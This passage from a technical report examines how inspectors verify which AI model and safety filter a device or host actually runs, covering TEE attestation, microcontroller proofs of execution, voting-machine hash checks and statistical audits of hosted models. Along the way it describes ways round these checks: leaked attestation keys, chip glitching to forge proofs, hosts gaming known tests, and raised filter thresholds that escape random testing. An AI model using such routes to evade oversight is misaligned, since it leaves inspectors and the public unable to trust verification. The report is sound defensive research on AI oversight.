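| AttestLLM, 8-bit | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Whole model in the TEE, 4-bit | 472.8% | 87.8% |
| Whole model in the TEE, 8-bit | 626.3% | 247.2% |

This overhead looks acceptable for a phone, but Zhang and colleagues present AttestLLM as protection for device manufacturers' intellectual property. The TEE sends no signed report to outsiders. The manufacturer could also put valid marks into a model that no regulator had approved, and the marks don't cover a separate filter. The design would treat owners who wanted to run a different model on their own phones as attackers. It also assumes the operating system is trustworthy, so it depends on something like Verified Boot to keep that system intact.

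AttestLLM is fairly typical in whom it protects. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on the security of AI models that run on users' devices. About half of the proposed defences addressed attacks on intellectual property, such as model theft, compared with only about a quarter of the attack papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers covered inputs crafted to make a model go wrong, but the review found no papers on defending against them.

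### Leaked phone keys

Key attestation, like attestation on servers, depends on keys staying secret. Phone makers traditionally installed attestation keys at the factory and gave the same key to a batch of phones, typically 100,000 or more, so that nobody could use the key to track one person. Some of these keys have leaked, and someone who has one can make a modified phone look like a locked one with official software.

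Google publishes a list of revoked certificates and tells verifiers in its documentation to check it. But revoking a shared key makes the uncompromised phones in the same batch fail the check. Misuse of a shared key is also harder to notice, because thousands of uncompromised phones can have the same factory key.

Newer Android phones get short-lived certificates from Google's servers instead. Google requires this for phones that launch with Android 13 or later. A stolen certificate expires fairly soon, and Google can revoke one phone's certificates without affecting a whole batch of phones. But the phone has to contact Google from time to time for new certificates, so if the hospital kept its phones offline, they could eventually run out of valid ones.

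### Who decides which systems count

GrapheneOS, which makes an independent, security-focused version of Android, objects to how companies use these tools. In a post that Tsai quotes, it argues that their purpose is "disallowing people from using hardware and software not approved by Apple or Google." It says that Play Integrity already requires hardware attestation for its highest level, and that Google is gradually extending the requirement to a more commonly used level. Banks and government services are the main adopters so far. GrapheneOS expects less competition in phones and operating systems in the long term as a result.

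The same dispute has arisen over the European Union's age-verification app, which lets people prove they are over a certain age without giving their name or date of birth. The project's documentation listed Google's and Apple's services as the way to verify the app and the device. One critic urged the developers to drop the plan because it would deepen Europe's dependence on American companies. Others worried about people who use Linux, alternative versions of Android or copies of the app they have compiled themselves.

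A maintainer of the project confirmed that hardware-bound attestation is mandatory. The project requires it because a proof of age is of little use if people can copy it, so the app keeps its keys in protected hardware, where users can't clone them or move them to a modified app. That is a good reason to protect the keys, but protecting them doesn't require Google or Apple to decide which operating systems are acceptable. A server that uses Android's key attestation directly can see which public key verified the phone's operating system and could accept the one that belongs to GrapheneOS, while a server that uses Play Integrity gets only Google's verdict.

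Relying on the platform owner also weakens the inspector's evidence. Google made the nurse's Pixel, its operating system and the model, and it holds the root key for attestation and runs the log. Attestation and the log can help the inspector catch a nurse or reseller who has altered the phone's software, but if she suspects that Google changed the model, nearly all her evidence comes from Google.

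## VECODI: proof of execution on a microcontroller

Many AI models run on devices much smaller than a phone. A *microcontroller* is a cheap chip that combines a processor and a little memory, usually to do one job in a sensor, a smart meter or a medical monitor. Suppose the hospital mounts a small camera above each bed. A model on the camera's microcontroller classifies each picture as "patient in bed" or "bed empty" and sends out only the result, so no pictures leave the device. The health ministry's inspector wants to know whether a reported "patient in bed" came from that camera and the approved model.

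The smallest microcontrollers have almost no room for security features. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes chips with 4 to 16 KB of working memory, for which even the cheapest separate security chip would cost about ten times as much as the microcontroller. Some larger microcontrollers have TrustZone-M, a TEE from the chip designer Arm that divides the chip into a protected *Secure World* and an ordinary *Non-Secure World*. Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on a board with 256 KB of working memory, including 64 KB for the Secure World. Microcontrollers also lack the circuitry for virtual memory, so they can't run a hypervisor like the one in AttestLLM.

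Even models made for such chips are too big for that protected memory. *IP Protection in TinyML*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, lists seven standard models for tasks such as recognising a spoken keyword. They take up 145 to 420 KB each, between two and seven times the 64 KB on VECODI's board.

### From attestation to proof of execution

Attestation came late to these chips. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) found little work on attestation for TrustZone-M, although Trusted Firmware-M, a reference version of the Secure World's software, already offered a basic attestation service. *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token* (Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, 2025) later defined a common format for attestation reports.

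Even when a device has a valid attestation report, its sensor readings may not come from the approved program. Suppose the bed camera passes attestation at 9:00 and reports "in bed" at 9:01. The approved program was in its memory at 9:00, but other software could have sent the message without taking a picture. Malware could also alter the program before it runs and restore it before the next check.

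An early design called SMART tried to solve this by attesting the program and then immediately starting it. According to De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, that shows only that the program started, because malware could interrupt it or the device could lose power before it finished. In their design, the device runs the program first and attests afterwards, and it produces no proof if anything interfered in between. Their design needed extra circuitry on the chip, whereas VECODI uses TrustZone-M, which manufacturers already build in.

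### Protecting all of the model or part of it

One approach is to run the whole model in the Secure World. When the model fits there, Wang and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 0.0026%. When it doesn't, the chip has to keep moving encrypted pieces in and out of external storage, and the average slowdown was 15% before they optimised the process. On PCs and phones, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a slowdown of up to 50 times in *TEESlice*.

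Kiri and colleagues also object to this approach on security grounds. Running a model takes tens of thousands of lines of code, which would have the same privileges as the code that protects the device's keys. A bug in the image processing could then expose the attestation key.

The other approach splits the model, keeping a few sensitive layers in the Secure World and the rest in ordinary memory. This needs less protected memory, but the chip loses time whenever it switches between the two worlds, and the Secure World must still contain the code that runs its layers.

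Splitting may not keep the model secret either. Developers often build a private model from a public one, and Li and colleagues tested five kinds of split against attackers who had the public model. The attackers' copies of the private model were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as when a TEE protected all of it. With no protection, the copies were 4.57 times as accurate, so the weakest splits gave almost no protection. Li and colleagues propose splitting the model before training it on private data, so that only the protected parts learn from that data.

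Kiri and colleagues compared VECODI with four earlier designs based on TrustZone and found that none let an outsider verify a result.

### How VECODI runs a model

VECODI keeps the model and its code in ordinary memory, in an area that the Secure World can lock. While the model is idle, the area stays locked so that other software can't read or change it. To run the model, the Secure World switches off *interrupts*, the signals that let other software take over the processor, then unlocks the area. The chip has only one processor core, so nothing else can run until the model finishes and the Secure World locks the area again. The model's code never gains access to the Secure World.

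In the bed-camera example, the vendor provides the model, the hospital uses it and the inspector checks the proofs.

1. **Provisioning.** The vendor combines the camera's driver and the code that runs the model in one program, P. It encrypts the part of the model that it wants to keep secret and installs everything on the device. The Secure World stores a hash of the program and model files, the decryption key and the vendor's public key.
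2. **Authorisation.** The hospital asks the vendor for permission to use the model. The vendor signs a token that contains the hospital's public key and a maximum number of uses, and the device checks and stores these terms.
3. **Inference.** The Secure World hashes the installed files again and continues only if the hash matches. It then locks the area and decrypts the secret part of the model there. The hospital sends a signed request with a new counter number. If the request is valid and within the limit, P takes a picture and the model classifies it.
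4. **Proof checking.** The device returns the result with a proof, and the inspector checks the signature and compares the contents with the values she expects.

### A proof without the picture

The proof is a signature made with the device's secret key:

proof = Sign(P, counter number, model identifier, public settings, result, vendor's public key).

The Secure World does not sign the picture. It signs the other items only after P, which contains the code that reads the camera, has run from beginning to end without interruption. An inspector who recognises P therefore knows, without seeing the picture, that it arrived through the camera's connection and went straight to the model.

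Suppose the proof covers "in bed" with counter number 57. If malware changes the result to "bed empty", the signature no longer matches. If malware replaces the model file in storage, the hash check in step 3 fails and the model doesn't start. The inspector can recognize an old proof by its counter number only if she knows the current number, and Kiri and colleagues suggest that she get it from a trusted source such as the vendor. She also can't tell from the counter when the camera took the picture.

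Because the picture stays private, the inspector can't compare it with the result to tell whether the model classified it correctly. With Proof-of-Guardrail, a pharmacist can at least compare the signed hash with the question she typed. The proof also covers only what happens after the picture reaches the chip. If somebody hung a photograph of an occupied bed in front of the lens, the camera would produce a valid proof of "in bed".

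### Results on the development board

Kiri and colleagues used a 110 MHz development board and a small ResNet image classifier. They encrypted its last three layers, about half the model.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | 76.4 KB, of which 38.6 KB is encrypted |
| One classification without VECODI | 1,160.93 ms |
| One classification with VECODI | 1,161.76 ms |
| Signing the proof | 230.38 ms |
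| Checking, locking and decrypting, usually once per session | 76.57 ms |
| Code added to the Secure World | 1,523 lines, against 34,865 with the whole model there |

The added time is 0.83 ms, or 0.07%. This figure excludes signing time, because any design that authenticates its results would need a signature. That is fair for comparing designs, but if a hospital's cameras currently sign nothing, each result would take about 20% longer.

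The team also connected a camera and classified ten images in a row. Classification took an average of 1,428.42 ms per image with VECODI and 1,427.57 ms without it. They also tried to read the locked memory, overwrite the protected code, reuse an old request, exceed the usage limit and forge the link between a request and its model. The device blocked every attempt, but they tested each type of attack only once.

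By the paper's count, VECODI reduces trusted code by 95.64% compared with a baseline the team built. The baseline puts the whole model and its code in the Secure World, but the model is about 12 KB too big to fit there, so the team had to time the baseline in ordinary memory. The count appears to leave out Trusted Firmware-M, which VECODI extends.

The inspector still depends on the code that VECODI moved out of the Secure World. Kiri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a correct result if P has a vulnerability. Keeping P outside the Secure World protects the device's keys and other secure functions from a bug in P, but it doesn't make P's results more reliable.

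This demonstration is very far from running a language model. The smaller of the first two Gemini Nano models is nearly 12,000 times as large as this classifier. The board needs more than a second to classify one picture, and a language model has to run again for each token it generates. *TZ-LLM* (2025) uses TrustZone to protect language models, but with the version for the much larger chips in mobile devices.

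Switching off interrupts prevents the device from doing anything else for more than a second. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) warns that small disruptions to the timer signals can add up until the device's clock is wrong. A bed camera could probably tolerate these problems, but a heart monitor that has to sound an alarm might not.

*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes a system that allows interrupts on the same model of chip. It detects interference with the paused program and records where each interrupt occurred and how long it lasted, so the verifier can judge whether the interrupt was harmless. Kiri and colleagues mention interrupt support as a possible extension of VECODI but haven't built it.

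### An honest vendor and an untampered chip

VECODI is most useful if the vendor and the hospital are both honest but malware has infected the camera. This is a realistic danger because malware often targets cheap connected devices. The design handles other problems the inspector may suspect less well.

Kiri and colleagues assume that the vendor is trustworthy, reasoning that it can already choose the model and so gains nothing by faking the model's results. This makes sense for a customer who only wants the vendor's product. But a vendor would gain by getting one model approved and then shipping a cheaper one, and the ministry wants to catch that substitution.

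If the inspector had recorded the approved model's identifier, she would notice a simple swap. But the vendor also installs the device's cryptographic material and is responsible for P working correctly, so her evidence depends on the vendor's honesty from the start. Kiri and colleagues describe a variant that uses fewer resources by replacing the signatures with shared secret keys. To keep those keys from outsiders, the vendor could check the proofs itself, but the inspector would then have to ask the vendor whether a proof was valid.

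VECODI's usage limit, meant to stop people from copying a model by running it thousands of times, also lets the vendor decide how many tests an inspector can run. Oesch and colleagues consider such tests the main way to detect a backdoor in an official release.

The design offers some protection against the holder, because copying the device's storage yields the secret part of the model only in encrypted form. But Kiri and colleagues exclude physical tampering with the chip and attacks that deduce secrets from side effects such as its power use.

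This kind of tampering is practical. In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) attacked four commercial chips with TrustZone-M, two of which had built-in countermeasures, and succeeded in about a day on average. A hospital that extracted a camera's signing key could forge proofs for that camera, much as the TEE.fail team forged reports from servers.

VECODI's board uses a chip from the STM32L5 family, which has a Level 2 security certificate, according to its maker, ST. The newer STM32U5 has a Level 3 certificate. According to PSA Certified, the certification scheme, Level 2 covers software attacks that an attacker could repeat across many devices, and Level 3 adds physical attacks. A Level 3 evaluation takes 35 working days, but a hospital could have the camera for years, which would leave an attacker more time than the evaluators had.

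## Voting machines and hosted open models: checks from outside

A proof from VECODI or an attestation report from a server can be trusted only if the key inside the device stays secret, and whoever holds the device may be able to extract it. Two practices already in use need no such key. US election officials compare hashes of the software on their voting machines with hashes from a test laboratory. Developers of *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, send test questions to the companies that host those models and compare the answers with their own.

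### From the trusted build to the county office

Voting machines resemble the hospital's box because they normally work without an internet connection and local officials may hold them for years. Congress created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) in 2002 to set standards for voting systems and provide for their testing and certification, according to the EAC's *VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026). Manufacturers take part voluntarily, as the EAC's *Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0* explains, but some states require it. Texas accepts only systems that a federally accredited laboratory has examined.

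The Election Assistance Commission's *Testing & Certification Program Manual, Version 2.0* lists three steps that remain after a voting system passes its tests and before it gets a certificate. The commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0* (2023) gives the contents of the deposit.

1. **Trusted build.** The tested source code becomes the finished program under the laboratory's supervision.
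2. **Deposit.** The laboratory sends the EAC the source code, the finished program, a description of the build environment and the *file signatures*, which here means hashes.
3. **Identification tools.** The manufacturer supplies tools that officials can use to check whether a machine has the certified software.

Officials then compare hashes when a machine arrives and, in some places, again around each election. A trusted build happens once and, unlike a reproducible build, can't be repeated by outsiders, so a county has to trust the laboratory.

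The health ministry's laboratory could likewise record the hashes of M, F, the system prompt and the thresholds when it tests them. The inspector would then have trusted reference values, which are otherwise missing when the weights are secret.

### A match with nothing

*Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0* (Mechler, 2020) describes how Mechler tried one manufacturer's comparison for the state of Texas. The manufacturer, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), makes ballot scanners and touchscreen voting devices. Its procedure for checking a scanner had four steps.

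1. An official exports the scanner's software to a USB drive.
2. The official copies ES&S's checking scripts and the file of trusted hashes to a second drive.
3. The official starts a separate computer from a Linux DVD, which leaves that computer's own disk unchanged.
4. The scripts hash the exported software and compare the results with the trusted file.

Mechler overlooked the instruction to copy the trusted hash file, so the script had nothing to compare with the hashes from the DS200, a polling-place scanner. It still printed "DS200 firmware matches Trusted Hash File." The scripts for ES&S's other scanners and its touchscreen devices had the same fault.

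The script used *diff*, a standard program that lists the differences between two files, and treated an empty list as a match. If one file is missing, diff lists no differences and sends an error message through a separate channel, which the script ignored. The error still appeared on the screen, just above the success message. Mechler pointed out that diff also returns a number, which is 0 if the files are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something went wrong. Checking this number would have exposed the mistake.

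Mechler found no altered voting software, but an official who made the same mistake would have got a "match" from any software. CITP Blog's *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* calls it unsurprising that federal certification missed the fault, because testers tend to check whether a system works when used as intended. The tool that compares the hashes therefore needs testing too, including with files that should fail.

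He found two other weaknesses. ES&S staff had been running the check for some customers, which he called a conflict of interest at best. Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* reports that another Texas examiner compared this to a fox guarding the hen house. The procedure for the computers that manage elections recorded "golden" hashes just after installation and compared later hashes only with those, so it would have missed software that was already wrong when installed.

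Hash checks in Texas found a mismatch on a related ES&S system, according to the news site WhoWhatWhy, which obtained the examiners' reports. The site attributes the mismatch to an uncertified installation method.

Mechler still recommended certification because the system counted votes correctly in a mock election. He advised counties to run the hash check themselves, with a second person watching. He also warned that he would not recommend future ES&S releases unless the company substantially improved the process.

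### Whether the machine can influence the result

Even a flawless comparison tool can give the wrong answer if the machine under test supplies the hashes. *Examination Report on the Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System* (Appel, 2025) examines this problem for Texas. Hart, another manufacturer, offers a built-in tool that makes the scanner report its own hashes, and a manual method in which an official copies the software files and hashes them separately. Almost all of the scanner's software is on a removable memory card. The most important exception is the *BIOS*, the first program to run, which is stored in a chip on the main circuit board.

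| Check | What does the hashing | What it can find | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in tool | The scanner's application software | The wrong version of the application, installed by accident | An altered application or operating system |
| Manual method | A program outside the scanner's application | An altered application | An altered operating system or BIOS |
| Extended manual method, which Appel suggests | The same, for every part of the card that shouldn't change | An altered application or operating system | An altered BIOS |
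| Automatic check at start-up | The BIOS, then the operating system | Changes since the last start, and an altered application | An altered BIOS, or a bug in the check |

The built-in tool has the same weakness as a hash reported by the hospital box's own software, so Appel considers it adequate for accidents but of little extra use against fraud. The manual method takes more work because officials have to break, record and replace a security seal. They might also damage the card's contents. Each scanner encrypts its operating system with a different key, so officials can't use one reference hash for the operating system on every scanner. They have to compare each scanner's hash with an earlier one from the same scanner.

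Appel advises officials who check only some of their machines to choose them at random. Random checks give limited assurance when few machines are altered. If 5 of a county's 100 scanners have altered software and officials check 10 at random, the chance that they miss all 5 is C(95, 10) / C(100, 10), or about 58%.

No hash method on the Hart system can detect an altered BIOS, and Appel concludes that nobody can be completely sure what software a voting machine contains. He recommends marking votes on paper and checking a random sample by hand. If the reported result is wrong, a *risk-limiting audit* with a risk limit of 5% has at least a 95% chance of correcting it, whatever software the scanners ran. The hospital's assistant produces nothing equivalent to a paper ballot. The box could log questions and answers, but its own software would write the log, so altered software could falsify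 it.

The manual method would still be useful to the inspector. She could take the disk out of the box, connect it to her laptop and hash the files, and a stolen attestation key would not help the hospital deceive her. She would notice a replaced copy of F or a single altered digit in a threshold, but only if the file was on her list. Hart's hash checks leave out the part of the card that holds the election's contests and candidates, because that part changes with each election. If a vendor kept F's thresholds among the settings the hospital may edit, the inspector's check would leave them out too.

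The hashes also show only what is on the disk during her visit. Mechler wants counties to check every machine before and after each election. The hospital uses its box every day, so it has no single period of use to check before and after.

### Moonshot's test for companies that host Kimi

The customer of a hosted model sees only its answers and can't remove a disk for inspection. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies run them and sell access. Moonshot noticed that the same model performed differently depending on the host.

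Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It focuses on *tool calls*, in which the model uses another program, for example to run a search. It reports an F1 score for how closely the host's model matches Moonshot's in when it calls a tool, and the share of calls in the correct format.

Moonshot's latest published results for individual hosts date from 15 November 2025. Two of 11 hosting companies fell below the pass mark for agreement on Kimi K2 Thinking, and two of 12 on an earlier version, K2 0905. This selection shows how varied the results were:

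| Model and pass mark for agreement | Host | Agreement | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking, 73% | Fireworks | Passed | 100% |
| | Together | Passed | 84.63% |
| | NovitaAI | 72.22% | 96.46% |
| | Chutes | 68.10% | 83.05% |
| K2 0905, 80% | NovitaAI | Passed | 100% |
| | Together | Passed | 71.96% |
| | Groq | 69.52% | 100% |
| | Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Some of the failures were large. On K2 Thinking, Chutes called a tool 3,657 times, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot's own service. NovitaAI failed narrowly. In Moonshot's repeated tests of its own service, the answers agreed with the reference answers only 76% of the time on average, so the pass mark had to be lower than that. A host whose changes lowered its score by two percentage points would probably pass.

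A low score doesn't prove that the host swapped the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tried to run Kimi K2 correctly on the standard program vLLM and at first got "broken" results. Moonshot traced many odd benchmark scores to hosts using the wrong settings for choosing words. It also tells hosts to add software that forces tool calls into the correct format, because the model alone can't guarantee it. The format score therefore partly measures this software.

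Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of tests, released with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. The tests first check whether the host enforces the required settings, then run five benchmarks covering text in images, other visual questions, mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics benchmark requires very long answers, which can expose damage from compression that short tests miss. Moonshot's own service scored 98.4% on it. The whole set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but its announcement gives scores only for its own service.

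None of these tests measures refusals or safety filters, and Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades. The published results for hosts also cover old models. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). The official weights of its predecessor, K3, are already in a 4-bit format (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*), so a host that serves K3 at 4 bits is not lowering the model's precision.

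### Why honest machines give different answers

Two untampered machines with identical weights can answer the same question differently. By design, a language model normally picks each token at random, using the probabilities it calculates for the possible next tokens. Rounding, which also makes training runs hard to repeat, can change the answer too. *LLM-42* (2026) connects these rounding differences to batching, because the other requests a server is processing can change the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded.

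Tiny differences in calculation can visibly change a model's answer. Suppose two machines use the same random number, 0.6000, and pick "yes" if its probability is higher. One calculates a probability of 0.6001 and the other 0.5999, so the first picks "yes" and the second picks something else. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers may then have little in common.

An auditor therefore can't treat every difference as a sign of cheating. Gao and colleagues proposed a statistical comparison in 2024, called *model equality testing*. The auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from the host and from a trusted copy, and calculates how similar they are:

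difference = similarity within the host's answers + similarity within the trusted answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups.

Similarity is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. For example, suppose that for a prompt with a one-word answer, the trusted copy returns "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the host returns "red" 90% of the time and "blue" otherwise. Two trusted answers match with probability 0.5, two host answers match with probability 0.82, and a trusted answer matches a host answer with probability 0.5. The difference is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32, whereas two identical models would give zero in the long run. To test whether a result could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the difference.

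*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated equality testing and other methods against hosts that quietly use a cheaper model. When the host had compressed a smaller model to 8 bits, equality testing with 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens detected the change in fewer than 20% of trials. The detection rate was usually about 5%, the same as the test's allowed false alarm rate.

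The team also trained classifiers to recognise compressed models from their writing. They used 10,000 training examples for each version of four models, with two kinds of 8-bit compression. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.65% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family with about 80%. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either. The models could usually name their family, but they gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make them claim to be another model.

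Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to each token are better evidence of which model is running than the text it produces, but four of the 11 services they surveyed didn't disclose them. They also warn that a host can recognise a well-known test and run the genuine model only for that test. Moonshot has published half of its tool-call questions, so the unpublished half is more useful for catching such a host.

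### Tests that allow for the noise

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each of the host's answers is to it. A token to which the copy gives a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Each answer gets a score:

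z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Honest hosts use different settings, which shift all their scores together. The method first finds the setting that brings the average score closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more than honest variation would explain.

The team tried it on real answers from 26 honest services, and no service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To simulate cheating, they mixed in real answers from cheaper models. This table gives the detection rates when 10% of 200 requests for Qwen3.8-27B went to another model:

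| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, host's usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an independent host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own service | 42% | 0% |

One audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The method seems good at detecting a model from another family, but the last row shows that it can completely miss the previous version of the same model.

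The test can be much stricter if the host cooperates. In *DiFR*, the host and the auditor use the same random seed, so the auditor can predict nearly every token, with only occasional differences due to rounding. This leaves the host very little room to run anything other than the claimed model. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the weights, so the method suits open models better than a vendor's secret M. A second version compares short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations.

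Other researchers are trying to remove the noise itself. *LLM-42* generates tokens in the usual fast way, recalculates them in a fixed order and releases only those that pass this check. It is mainly meant for finding bugs and training models, but an auditor with a matching set-up could look for exact agreement. *Vosti* (2026) addresses how to specify and verify inference that always gives the same output for the same input.

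### Questions that reach the safeguard

The inspector could test the hospital's box in a similar way by typing in questions and comparing its answers with those of the approved system at the ministry's laboratory. She would not need a network or the vendor's help during the visit. If she wrote new questions, the box could not recognise them from a list of known tests.

However, the model tests would be poor at finding changes to the safety wrapper. *API-TAIL* deliberately counts default system prompts and 8-bit weights as honest variation, since hosts have legitimate reasons to use both. But a line deleted from the system prompt may be the change an inspector needs to find.

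Questions chosen at random would rarely help her. If somebody altered F so that the box behaved differently on one request in 1,000, she would have an 18% chance of including such a request among 200 random questions. She would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance, and she would also have to recognise the difference.

Questions aimed at F would work better, but only some would reveal a change. Suppose a technician has raised F's blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. A blunt request for help with a poisoning might score 0.995, which F blocks at either setting, and a question about visiting hours might score 0.1, which F allows at either setting. Only requests that score between 0.5 and 0.99 reveal the change. If the ministry's laboratory has a copy of F, it can look for such requests before the visit. Otherwise she has to guess, and the box may pass the check because all her questions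 score outside that range.
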